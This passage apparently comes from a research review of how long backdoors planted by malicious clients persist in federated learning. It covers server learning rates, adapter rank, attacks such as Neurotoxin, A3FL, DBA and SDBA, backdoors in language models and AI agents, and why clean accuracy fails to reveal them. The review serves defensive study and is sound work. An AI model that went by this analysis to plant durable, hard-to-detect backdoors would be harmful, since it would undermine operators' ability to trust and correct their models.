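A few entries are hard to take literally. With the robust learning rate on CIFAR-10, for example, the patch has a lifespan of 97 rounds, even though its ASR averaged 11.3% in the last 30 rounds of the attack. An ASR that was mostly below 50% at the end of the attack can hardly have "remained" above 50% for another 97 rounds. It had peaked at 100%, so it probably swung widely from round to round, and the lifespan probably includes later rounds when it rose above 50% again.

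Two of the rules also lower accuracy too much to be practical. When trained on FEMNIST without any attack, the model reached 74.8% clean accuracy with FedAvg, 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

### The server's learning rate

As mentioned earlier, some servers multiply the average update by a learning rate of their own, here $\eta_s$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s\,\frac1K\sum_{k\in S_t}\Delta_k .$$

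With $\eta_s = 1$, this is plain FedAvg with equal shares. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher server rate, the patch attack took effect sooner and reached a higher ASR, but the backdoor also faded faster once the attack stopped. A rate of 0.1 had the opposite effects.

Both follow from the arithmetic of the earlier sections. Suppose an honest round at $\eta_s = 1$ leaves a share $a$ of the attacker's change in some direction. At a lower rate the server moves only part of the way, so the share left is

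$$1-\eta_s(1-a).$$

For the steepest direction in the earlier table of curvatures, $a$ is 0.904 and the change halves in about 7 rounds. Halving takes 14 rounds at a server rate of 0.5 and 72 at 0.1.

A lower server rate slows the attack in the same proportion. In the example with ten clients and one weight, the malicious client took 22 rounds to close nine-tenths of the distance to its target. At a server rate of 0.1 it needs 229 rounds, which still fits inside a 300-round window. A low rate therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep taking part, and it also slows the repair.

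Dao and colleagues recommend a server rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. Cutting the rate to a tenth can make the same backdoor last about ten times as many rounds, but the model also learns more slowly, so the backdoor does not necessarily survive more honest learning. A lifespan in rounds therefore means little when comparing papers unless the server rate is also known.

The server rate may also explain some of the differences in the table of combining rules. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every defence that has one. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg and norm clipping gave weak backdoors that faded slowly, while the median, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold gave backdoors with higher peaks and much shorter lifespans. This is the pattern to expect if FedAvg and norm clipping took small steps and the others took full ones. If so, some of these differences come from step size and would disappear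 at a common rate.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

IBA's lifespan of 299 rounds is weaker evidence of persistence than it appears, because Dao and colleagues observed that the ASR on CIFAR-10 reached 60% before the attacker began to poison the model. They call such a trigger a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that pushes almost any image towards a chosen label by exploiting what an unpoisoned model has already learned.

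If the threshold is 50%, a trigger that scores 60% on an unattacked model could have an unlimited lifespan without any backdoor. The attack would then account for at most 40 of IBA's 100 percentage points, and fewer if the trigger improved as its generator kept training.

BackFed's tests of detection methods suggest that IBA's high ASR on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from its trigger rather than from the malicious updates. The BackdoorIndicator method flagged 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA runs, yet the ASR was still 100%. In the A3FL runs it flagged 93.5%, and the ASR was 17.2%. Most of the updates it flagged were honest, so it would make a poor defence, but excluding the malicious ones largely defeated A3FL and made no visible difference to IBA. On this evidence, A3FL's long lifespan on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects a backdoor that remains in the model, and IBA's may not. Testing the final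 trigger on a model trained the same way without the attack would show how much of the ASR comes from the trigger alone.

### Durability methods and errors in earlier code

According to Dao and colleagues, the malicious clients in the original Neurotoxin and Chameleon experiments all trained on the same dataset. The original papers hardly discuss this assumption, but the methods worked differently when each malicious client had its own data, which is more realistic for hijacked phones.

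Dao and colleagues attribute this to the directions of the malicious updates. With different data, each Neurotoxin client avoids a different set of weights, and each Chameleon client learns a different way of representing the images. The combined change then spreads over more of the network, including weights that honest training updates often, and fades sooner. This fits the view that backdoors last longer in weights that are rarely updated. The implementation also matters, because clients that predict honest updates from the last change in the shared model, as described earlier for Neurotoxin, would all avoid the same weights regardless of their data.

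A second re-test was less favourable to Neurotoxin. In *SoK*, a review of distributed attacks that includes new experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared one Neurotoxin client with one ordinary malicious client on six combinations of dataset and model. The Neurotoxin client had a lower average ASR in all six, both at the end of the attack and after 100 more rounds with only honest clients. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, ASR fell over those rounds from 51.5% to 17.2% for the ordinary backdoor and from 43.2% to 13.4% for Neurotoxin, so each kept about a third of its ASR. Lian and colleagues warn that their adaptation of Neurotoxin may perform worse than the tuned original, but the result is still evidence against assuming that the method helps in every setting.

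Dao and colleagues also reviewed the code behind earlier results and reported several problems:

- Most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image's pixel values. In real use, the trigger is already in the image before any rescaling.
- A3FL's code limits triggered images to values between −2 and 2, although Dao and colleagues say the valid range is 0 to 1. Correcting this weakened the attack significantly.
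- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculates a distance that the defence DeepSight relies on. This made DeepSight much worse at spotting malicious updates.
- Besides reusing its poisoned data for testing, as mentioned earlier, *Neurotoxin* redirected only one class in its image attack, while most studies redirect all of them.

The point about A3FL depends on how its code scales the images. Two common conventions are to scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, or to subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a range of roughly −2 to 2 on CIFAR-10. In any case, A3FL reached an ASR of 98.2% in BackFed.

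Dao and colleagues state their general criticism more strongly in the version of BackFed for the 2026 ICLR conference. They write that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated the attacks' reported performance, and that several popular methods achieve only limited success under standard settings. In the first version, they also warn that a misplaced trigger or a badly tuned defence could distort BackFed's own results.

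### Distributed attacks: splitting the trigger or adding attackers

The largest reversal concerns DBA, which gives each malicious client one part of the trigger. The original 2020 paper reported that DBA was stronger and more persistent than an attack by one client with the whole trigger. In BackFed, it was weaker than the plain patch on both datasets. Dao and colleagues attribute this to BackFed's server selecting attackers at random, so the parts of the trigger rarely arrived together. In the original experiments, the attackers all took part in the same rounds. With that schedule restored, DBA had a higher ASR and lasted longer.

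Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated attacks and found little evidence about persistence in most of them. Twelve report no period of honest-only training, so they can't show that a backdoor persists after the attackers leave. The other seven measure persistence after different numbers of rounds (30, 50, 100 or 120), and one reports only the best of three runs. None compares its attack with Neurotoxin, Chameleon or IBA on a matched schedule.

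The review also identifies a flaw in the comparison behind DBA's reputation. Four attackers with parts of a trigger submit more poisoned updates than one attacker with the whole trigger, so DBA's advantage could come from the extra attackers. To test this, Lian and colleagues gave all four attackers the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, adding attackers made the backdoor more persistent, but splitting the trigger weakened it. The average ASR 100 honest rounds after the attack was 17.2% for one attacker, 53.2% for four with the whole trigger and 43.6% for four with one part each.

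The same pattern appeared in a close imitation of DBA's own set-up, where attackers take turns to submit scaled updates. After 100 honest rounds, the ASR for four attackers with parts of the trigger was 8.5 points higher than for a single attacker who contributed once. For four attackers with the whole trigger, it was 22.8 points higher, and one attacker who contributed four times came within about six points of that group. The number of malicious contributions explains most of the persistence that the DBA paper credited to splitting the trigger.

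Splitting the trigger appeared to help when its parts were far apart in the image. On CIFAR-10, the split backdoor was 16.6 points ahead of the whole one after 100 rounds. However, each configuration had only five runs. Even if all five agree in direction, a standard sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The same design helps show how much Liu and colleagues' attack gains from having 14 clients each train on a different combination of parts of the trigger, which the last section left open. Lian and colleagues gave 14 attackers either such combinations or the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10, the combinations raised the ASR after 100 honest rounds by 9.1 points, while going from one attacker to 14 with the whole trigger raised it by 58.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the gains were 1.9 and 83.4 points. So the combinations help, but far less than the additional attackers.

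### A fixed number of contributions, spread out or in a row

The last section found no test that changes only the spacing of malicious contributions and keeps their number the same. The review's data also come close to providing one. In one schedule, the server selected attackers at random over 200 rounds, and in the other, they took part in 20 consecutive rounds. The expected number of malicious updates was the same in both. The table gives the average ASR at the end of the attack window and after 100 honest rounds, with every attacker using the whole trigger.

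| Task and schedule | One attacker | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network, spread out | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network, in a row | 74.0% → 15.8% | 92.0% → 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 11-layer network, spread out | 46.3% → 23.7% | 81.1% → 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 11-layer network, in a row | 67.2% → 15.8% | 87.6% → 35.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, spread out | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% |
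| Fashion-MNIST, in a row | 41.8% → 11.5% | 98.5% → 43.7% |

Consecutive contributions produced a stronger backdoor than spread-out ones, but it faded faster. After 100 honest rounds, the spread-out attack had the higher average ASR in all six combinations of dataset and model, with either one or four attackers, although some of the gaps for one attacker were only about a percentage point. This supports the claim in *STAIN-FL* that sparse poisoning resists dilution better, for which that study's own figures gave only weak evidence.

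Spacing may not be the only reason for the difference. By the end of the longer window, the shared model had trained for 180 more rounds, so honest updates may have become smaller and overwritten less of the backdoor. With four attackers, the consecutive schedule also put all of them into the same rounds. The results for one attacker avoid this second problem and still show a difference in the same direction.

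### How far simulations represent deployed systems

Dao et al. and Lian et al. ran all these experiments in simulation, and several of the assumptions favour the attacker. Controlling 10% of the clients takes ten simulated clients in the CIFAR-10 runs, but would take 850,000 phones for the Japanese Gboard model described in the first section, which had 8.5 million contributing devices.

According to the later version of BackFed, most attacks need so much extra training that a server that stops waiting for slow clients might exclude the malicious ones. IBA, for instance, has malicious clients train their trigger generator until it reaches a set success rate, however long that takes. A3FL and IBA also need the malicious clients to exchange triggers during training.

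The honest clients' training is also unrealistic, though it is harder to tell here whether this makes backdoors look more or less persistent. In the 300 post-attack rounds on CIFAR-10, the server picks each honest client about 33 times, and the same 90 clients keep training on the same images. A phone in Gboard's English training could take part at most eight times in 5,000 rounds. FEMNIST is closer to this, with each honest client picked about three times. A real system also keeps receiving new data from new people, which might contradict the backdoor and wear it away faster, or might have nothing to do with the trigger. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks clients who join and leave unpredictably, as well as medical and time-series data.

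In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) object that most evaluations use corner patches or other triggers that are unlikely to arise in practice, and propose triggers that fit naturally into the image. If the earlier argument about rare triggers is right, backdoors with natural triggers may not last as long as those tested with corner patches.

None of these experiments can show how often such backdoors occur in deployed models. Operators normally can't measure the attack success rate, so the absence of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that they are rare.

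## What changes when the federation adapts a large pretrained model?

Most experiments so far trained a fairly small network and let clients change every weight. Many federations now start from a large pretrained model and use the clients' data only to adapt it to a task. A phone usually can't retrain all the weights of such a model, so clients train a small number of added weights instead. With fewer trainable weights, a backdoor takes longer to plant but can last much longer once fully planted.

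### Low-rank adaptation

The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times n}.$$

Clients train only $A$ and $B$ and send the changes to the server, which averages them. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$ and limits how many independent directions the added matrix can act in. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-2 adapter for it has only 3,072.

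In the standard version, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from the pretrained model. Vuillod and colleagues used a variant called PiSSA, which starts $A$ and $B$ from the strongest components of the pretrained matrix and freezes the rest. They report reaching the same conclusions with the standard version.

When clients train only an adapter and the pretrained weights stay frozen, a backdoor they plant sits in the adapter. An operator could remove it by deleting the adapter, but that would also delete everything the model has learned from the honest clients.

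### A 30-round attack

Vuillod and colleagues adapted a vision transformer, an image model with 85.9 million weights, to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use. They used the 1,500-round set-up described earlier, with 5 malicious clients among 100, and added norm clipping in every round. They compared ranks 2, 8 and 32 with training all the weights. At rank 2, clients trained about 81,400 weights, roughly a thousandth of the model, yet every version reached about 97% clean accuracy.

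The experiments covered four attacks: a fixed red patch, the distributed attack (DBA), Neurotoxin and A3FL. With an attack window of 30 rounds, a lower rank gave a weaker backdoor. The red patch's attack success rate at the end of the window was 92% at rank 32, 87% at rank 8 and 83% at rank 2.

The backdoors then faded at very different speeds despite these seemingly small differences. A3FL's 60% lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 and 90 at rank 8. In runs without a time limit, A3FL reached an ASR of 95% by round 18 at rank 32 and by round 26 at rank 8. With a 30-round window, poisoning would therefore continue for about 12 rounds after that point at rank 32 and 4 at rank 8, which may explain much of the gap in lifespan.

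The window was short because the model learned the ordinary task first. The patch's ASR didn't start to rise until about round 15, even though malicious clients could take part from the start. Depending on the rank, reaching 95% ASR took 3.6 to 5 times as many rounds as reaching 95% clean accuracy. A 30-round attack therefore stopped while some of the backdoors were still getting stronger, and Vuillod and colleagues concluded that it couldn't show how rank affects persistence.

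### A 200-round attack

With an attack window of 200 rounds, the order reversed, and the backdoor lasted longest at the lowest rank. The next table gives the results for the patch, including those for two other datasets. The planting time is the number of rounds until the ASR first exceeds 95%.

| Measure | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to 95% clean accuracy, EuroSAT | 12 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
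| Planting time, EuroSAT | 53 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| 60% lifespan, EuroSAT | over 1,500 | 960 | 767 | 330 |
| 60% lifespan, GTSRB | 986 | 887 | 699 | 365 |
| 60% lifespan, CIFAR-10 | 230 | 203 | 200 | 90 |

It is unclear which round these lifespans count from, but the starting point doesn't affect their order. The order is the same on all three datasets, although the lifespans for the three ranks are close together on CIFAR-10. Rank had the same effect in a second type of vision transformer.

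The individual lifespans are less reliable than their order. When the malicious clients poisoned twice as much of their data, the rank-2 backdoor lasted 1,166 rounds on EuroSAT. With four times as much, it again lasted over 1,500. Poisoning more data presumably didn't shorten the lifespan and then lengthen it, so differences of a few hundred rounds may be noise.

In a test with only two malicious clients, slower planting at a low rank offset slower fading. The attack took 186 rounds to reach 95% at rank 2 and 88 at rank 32, which left 14 rounds in the attack window at rank 2 and 112 at rank 32. The backdoor's lifespans were almost equal, at 589 rounds for rank 2 and 577 for rank 32. A low rank thus prolonged the backdoor only when the attacker had time to plant it thoroughly.

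### Why a lower rank slows the fading

Vuillod and colleagues suggest that a lower rank slows training as a whole, which delays the overwriting of the backdoor. A single training step shows how this could happen. Let $G$ be the gradient of the honest loss with respect to the full matrix $W$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Training all the weights changes $W$ by $-\eta G$. Training $A$ and $B$ changes their product, for a small step, by about

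$$-\eta\left(AA^{\top}G + G\,B^{\top}B\right).$$

Both $AA^{\top}$ and $B^{\top}B$ have rank at most $r$, so they pass on only the parts of $G$ that lie along the adapter's own directions. The rest of the honest correction has no effect in that step. The malicious client's gradient goes through the same filter, so a low rank slows both the attack and the repair, as the low server learning rate did in the previous section.

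The table partly supports this explanation. On EuroSAT, lowering the rank from 32 to 2 doubles the time the model needs to learn the ordinary task and nearly doubles the time needed to plant the backdoor, while the backdoor's lifespan grows from 767 rounds to over 1,500. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the lifespan grows by only 41% and 15%. The rank-2 backdoor may therefore last more rounds only because the model learns less from honest participants in each round.

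The fully trained model lost the backdoor in roughly half the time that the model with rank-32 adapters did. Slower learning can't explain this difference, because both models learned the task and the backdoor at about the same speed. The number of weights that honest participants' training can change may matter more. When Vuillod and colleagues added adapters to more layers, the backdoor's lifespan became shorter and closer to its lifespan in the fully trained model.

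They also measured how much the trained weights changed over every 50 rounds. After round 500, the changes were about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than in the fully trained model, and about 10 times smaller at rank 32. Comparing changes in $AB$ with changes in $W$ would be fairer, because the effect of changing an entry of $A$ depends on the values in $B$, while a change to an entry of $W$ acts directly.

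Plots of the models' internal features are consistent with this. At the end of the attack, both the rank-2 model and the fully trained one grouped triggered images near the target class. A thousand rounds later, the rank-2 model still grouped them there, but the fully trained model placed them with their true classes.

### A different ranking of attacks

The length of the attack window also changed which attack looked most persistent. With all the weights trainable and a 30-round window, A3FL's backdoor lasted longest, and DBA and Neurotoxin did slightly better than the plain patch. With a 200-round window, the order changed greatly, and DBA did particularly well once it had time to plant its backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that A3FL appeared persistent because it planted its backdoor quickly.

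Rank changed the order again, and at rank 2 with the long window, DBA and Neurotoxin had shorter lifespans than the patch. Planting times were practically equal in the table Vuillod and colleagues report, at 51 rounds for DBA, 52 for Neurotoxin and 53 for the patch, although they write that DBA and Neurotoxin were slower to plant. An attack designed for durability in a small network trained from scratch had no advantage here.

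### Resetting the adapter a little at a time

A low adapter rank slows the planting of a backdoor but makes the backdoor last longer once planted. Vuillod and colleagues therefore propose keeping the rank low and regularly resetting part of the adapter. Every five rounds, the system resets a different 1% of the adapter's weights to their starting values, and the next round of training updates them again. Resetting all the weights once takes 500 rounds.

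With resets, the patch's backdoor in the rank-2 model disappeared within a few hundred rounds, compared with over 1,500 without them. Clean accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. The effect was the same for the other three attacks. The method doesn't require the operator to know the trigger or identify the attacker.

Resetting doesn't prevent a backdoor from returning, because malicious clients who are still present can poison the reset weights again. The honest clients must also be able to relearn whatever the reset erased. This was easy on EuroSAT, where the same clients kept training on the same images, but it could be harder if the clients whose data originally taught the model that information had left.

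### Harder to plant or harder to erase?

Two studies outside federated learning also found that a lower rank makes a backdoor harder to plant. In one of them, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues poisoned the training data of BERT-large, a language model, on six text-classification tasks. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full training on most of the tasks, by up to 30% on two. Across ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks gave less resistance.

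Their theory relies on the filter described above. $B$ is normally zero at the start of training, so only the term with $AA^{\top}$ remains at first (their notation swaps the two matrices). All but $r$ of its eigenvalues are zero, which leaves fewer directions in which training can connect a trigger to a label. The theory treats the network as infinitely wide, so it is only a rough guide to real models.

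Liang and colleagues trained the high-rank adapters at a tenth of the learning rate they used for low-rank ones. A lower learning rate should make a backdoor harder to plant, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the high-rank adapters were easier to poison. Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still performs well on the task, but they found that low-rank adapters lose more accuracy when an attacker mislabels training data at random.

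Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a sharper effect in Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The adapter was trained to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed at about 96%.

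Rank 8 may still be able to hold a strong backdoor. At rank 16, an attack with about a quarter fewer poisoned examples reached a similar ASR of 56.1%, so the lower rank may only raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Lelle also found that a 7-billion-weight version of the model learned the backdoor from far fewer examples, so the protection at a given rank may shrink as models grow.

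*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports similar evidence from a federation of language models. Planting a backdoor in a question-answering model was noticeably harder at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with all weights trainable. The attacker was the server itself, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a malicious participant leaves.

These studies support choosing a low rank to keep backdoors out. They don't measure what happens to backdoors during later honest training, so they don't contradict the longer lifespans that Vuillod and colleagues found at low rank. A low rank may help an operator who expects only brief attacks, but under a long attack it may leave a backdoor that is harder to remove.

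Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, directly studied whether training erases a backdoor, but they put the backdoor in the pretrained model itself. They then trained the model on clean data, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. In one test on film reviews with RoBERTa, another language model, full training cut the ASR to 13.8%, while LoRA left it at 99.7%. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, however, both methods left the ASR above 98% in all six comparisons.

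They argue that low rank is not the main reason. Suppose the adapter is multiplied by a factor $s$ before the system adds it to the frozen weights. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that the model gives the right answer on triggered inputs once

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}} .$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the frozen matrix and the adapter, the most that each can stretch an input. $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures the strength of the backdoor, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures how strongly the adapter favours the right answer, minus its response to the trigger. The rank doesn't appear in the formula. In the reported measurements, $\sigma_{\Delta}$ was far smaller than $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, so an ordinary adapter was too weak to outweigh the backdoor.

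Increasing $s$ after training left the ASR near its maximum at first, then lowered it sharply, as the formula predicts. Very large values of $s$ also lowered clean accuracy.

When the backdoor is in the frozen pretrained weights, honest training can't change those weights and has to counteract their effect. When a federated client plants the backdoor, it is in the adapter, which honest clients do change. In both cases, the backdoor may survive because honest training changes the model only a little.

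### Persistence in federated language models

Vuillod and colleagues tested only image models and identify language models as the next step. Choe and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed persistence figures for federated language models. Their attack, SDBA, confines the malicious changes to a few layers that retain a backdoor well. They compared it with an ordinary attack and Neurotoxin on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, using a small recurrent network with 10 million weights, trained from scratch, and a pretrained GPT-2 with 124 million. Clients could train all the weights, so these results don't involve LoRA.

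There were 8,000 clients, and one of the ten participants in each round of the attack was malicious. The attack lasted 100 rounds for the small network and 30 for GPT-2. The table gives backdoor lifespans in rounds. Norm clipping and added noise were both tested as defences on GPT-2.

| Attack | Small network, 3% threshold | GPT-2, 50% threshold | GPT-2 with norm clipping, 50% | GPT-2 with noise, 50% |
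|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 | 355 | not reported | not reported |
| Neurotoxin | 118 | 391 | 423 | 188 |
| SDBA | 166 | 565 | 561 | 380 |

The GPT-2 lifespans may or may not include the 30 attack rounds. The paper's formula measures lifespan from the first attack round, which would leave 325, 361 and 535 rounds after the attack for the three backdoors in GPT-2 without a defence. But Choe and colleagues describe the small network's lifespans as rounds after the attack ended, and a lifespan of 36 rounds can't include a 100-round attack that kept the attack success rate high.

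By either measure, the ordinary backdoor lasted at least nine times as long in GPT-2 as in the small network, even though the attack was shorter and the threshold much stricter. Choe and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's size, which they say makes a backdoor harder to overwrite. But GPT-2 was also pretrained, had a different architecture and was attacked with a different trigger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

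Neurotoxin extended the ordinary backdoor's lifespan in GPT-2 by only about a tenth, which agrees with the small gain in its original test on that model. SDBA lasted longest in GPT-2 when it did not avoid the weights that honest clients update most, which Neurotoxin does avoid. SDBA's advantage in GPT-2 must therefore come from its choice of layers.

Noise halved Neurotoxin's lifespan in GPT-2 and cut SDBA's by about a third, while norm clipping shortened neither by more than a few rounds. Under norm clipping, SDBA's lifespan was 561 rounds at both the 50% and the 20% threshold. Either the attack success rate fell from above 50% to below 20% within a round, or the run ended there and the true lifespan is longer.

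Choe and colleagues also tested T5, a question-answering model with 220 million weights, and found that SDBA outlasted Neurotoxin there too. In the other recent measurement, by Dao and colleagues, text backdoors kept an ASR above 95% for 200 honest rounds. Their two models were ALBERT, a compact transformer, and a small recurrent network. The recurrent network's ASR fell by less than 1% in the last 50 rounds, so model size can't be the only reason for long persistence.

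There appear to be no comparable figures for language models with billions of weights. Research on federations that adapt these models has concentrated on how backdoors get in and how to block them. *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on one such defence, still calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

The closest evidence comes from models trained by a single developer. Cui and colleagues found that common backdoors in language models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Training methods meant to prevent forgetting made the backdoors last longer, as FedProx did in most of the image experiments described earlier.

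*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors in AI agents through two stages of training without poisoned data. The first stage used 5,000 examples of successfully completed software tasks, and it reduced an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-weight model and to 49% in a 3-billion-weight one. The second stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. It didn't weaken the backdoor further, and the ASR ended at 44% in the larger model and 55% in the smaller one. In another version of the attack on the larger model, the ASR rose from 51% to 70% during this stage.

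## Why does clean accuracy look normal while the backdoor remains?

In the satellite-image experiments of the last section, clean accuracy was about the same in every version of the model, but the backdoor lasted several times as long in some versions as in others. Clean accuracy reveals little about the backdoor because ordinary test images rarely contain the trigger, and the malicious client trained its model to do well on ordinary images. Honest training also doesn't correct changes in the weights that don't show up on honest data, so the backdoor can remain while clean accuracy looks normal.

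In a typical result from *CrowdGuard* (2022), a paper on defences, the model had a clean accuracy of 62.0% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after one round of training on CIFAR-10 without an attack. When 9 of the 20 clients attacked in that round, clean accuracy was 61.5% and the ASR was 80%.

### Too few triggered test images

If 5 of 10,000 test images show a car with a racing stripe and a backdoor makes the model mislabel all five, clean accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points. If a share $q$ of the test images contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower clean accuracy by at most $q \times \text{ASR}$, apart from any side effects on other images. For an artificial trigger such as the white square, $q$ is zero, so a backdoor can work every time and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

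A fall of 0.05 points is too small to notice. The test images are only a sample of the images the model might meet, and for a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 points, six times the effect of the backdoor. Testing successive models on the same images cancels much of this error, but honest training also moves the accuracy up and down. *STAIN-FL* reports swings of 2 to 3 points per round on non-IID data without any attack, and for that reason counts an attack as stealthy if it costs less than 5 points. A backdoor would have to mislabel 300 of the 10,000 images to match a 3-point swing.

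Small test sets make this worse. The one in *STAIN-FL* has 380 videos, half of which show crimes. A 5-point drop in accuracy is 19 videos, so a backdoor could make the model miss 18 of the 190 crimes, nearly one in ten, and still stay under the limit.

### The attacker trained for the same figure

The attacker trains the model to preserve clean accuracy, which makes clean accuracy a less reliable check for a backdoor. As the first section described, a malicious client's loss includes the ordinary loss, so its training penalizes any version of the backdoor that noticeably harms ordinary predictions.

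A simple calculation shows how this affects the weights. Suppose the model has converged and the malicious client moves it a distance $\delta_i$ in one direction. This raises the ordinary loss by about $\tfrac12 h_i\delta_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature in that direction, and lowers the backdoor loss by about $g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ measures how much the direction helps the backdoor. With the weight $\lambda$ on the backdoor loss, the best distance is

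$$\delta_i = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{g_i}{h_i}.$$

If two directions help the backdoor equally, but one has a curvature of 10 and the other 0.01, the best distance to move is 1,000 times as long in the flatter direction. A real client would stop training long before moving that far, so curvature mainly limits movement in the steep direction. Even an attacker who ignores later rounds therefore has some reason to favour flat directions, though less reason than one who designs the attack to last.

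Attackers' attempts to preserve clean accuracy don't always work. In *STAIN-FL*, continuous attacks under FedAvg lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.5 points during the attack, compared with 1.7 points for intermittent attacks. A malicious client also has only its own data, and a weight change that barely affects the loss on its images may sharply increase the loss on another client's.

### What honest data doesn't show, it doesn't correct

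As in the section on honest training, let $\tilde w$ be the weights of a twin model trained without the attack and $\tilde w+\delta$ those of the attacked model. For a small $\delta$, the difference between their losses on honest data is

$$F(\tilde w+\delta)-F(\tilde w) \approx \nabla F\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the honest loss and $H$ its Hessian, both at $\tilde w$. If both terms are close to zero, the two models do equally well on honest data. Nobody could tell them apart by their loss, and probably not by their accuracy, which changes only when an image's highest-scoring label changes.

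According to the recursion that Sun and colleagues derived, an honest training step changes $\delta$ by about $-\eta H\delta$. It remains to show that a small $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ goes with a small $H\delta$. If the honest loss has no negative curvature, $H$ can be written as $B^{\top}B$ for some matrix $B$, and

$$\delta^{\top}H\delta = \lVert B\delta\rVert^2 .$$

This is zero only if $B\delta=0$, and then $H\delta=B^{\top}B\delta=0$. So honest training does not alter a change that adds nothing to the quadratic term.

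The two quantities are linked even when neither is exactly zero. For a change of size $\delta$ in a single direction with a small curvature $h$, the rise in the honest loss is $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, and honest training with $J$ local steps per round halves the change in about $\ln 2/(J\eta h)$ rounds. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{rise in loss}\times\text{halving time} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{2J\eta}\,\delta^2 .$$

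The curvature has dropped out. Among changes of the same size, one that is a tenth as visible in the loss lasts ten times as long. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps, as before, a change of 0.2 gives the following figures:

| Curvature $h$ | Rise in honest loss | Rounds until half is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 693 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

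The gradient term affects how visible the change is but not how long it lasts, because it doesn't enter the recursion. The term is small near convergence, but early in training a change could show up clearly in the loss and still persist.

The link can fail in several ways. The expansion is local, so after a large scaled-up update the curvature at $\tilde w$ may not predict the loss at $\tilde w+\delta$. When some curvature is negative, honest training can also alter a change that barely affects the loss. For example, equal movements along directions with curvatures of 1 and −1 cancel in the quadratic term, but honest training shrinks the first and enlarges the second.

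An invisible change can also fade, because training may alter the weights in ways that don't come from the honest loss. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, has the same effect on $\delta$ as adding a little curvature in every direction. At a typical strength of 0.0005, with the learning rate and local steps used above, it would halve a change in a perfectly flat direction in about 13,900 rounds.

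Noise can act much faster. Sun and colleagues had honest clients add noise to weights that seemed to have low curvature. In their tests with one mislabelled image, the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50% within five rounds, even on non-IID data.

### A steady or rising curve

If $\delta$ barely affects the honest loss, the attacked model's clean accuracy stays close to the twin's whether or not the backdoor is fading. After an operator removes a malicious client, clean accuracy may hold steady or climb over the next few hundred rounds. It climbs because honest clients are still training both models on the ordinary task. An operator who sees this may conclude that the model has recovered even if the backdoor remains.

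Even a full recovery in clean accuracy after a dip during the attack doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because honest training first removes the part of the attacker's change that lowered accuracy. Suppose the attacker has moved the model by 0.2 in a direction where the honest loss has a curvature of 1, and by 0.2 in another where the curvature is 0.001. After 50 honest rounds, less than 1% of the first change is left, and the rise in the honest loss has shrunk by 99.9%. But 99.5% of the second change remains, and if the backdoor depends mainly on that change, it should work almost as well as before.

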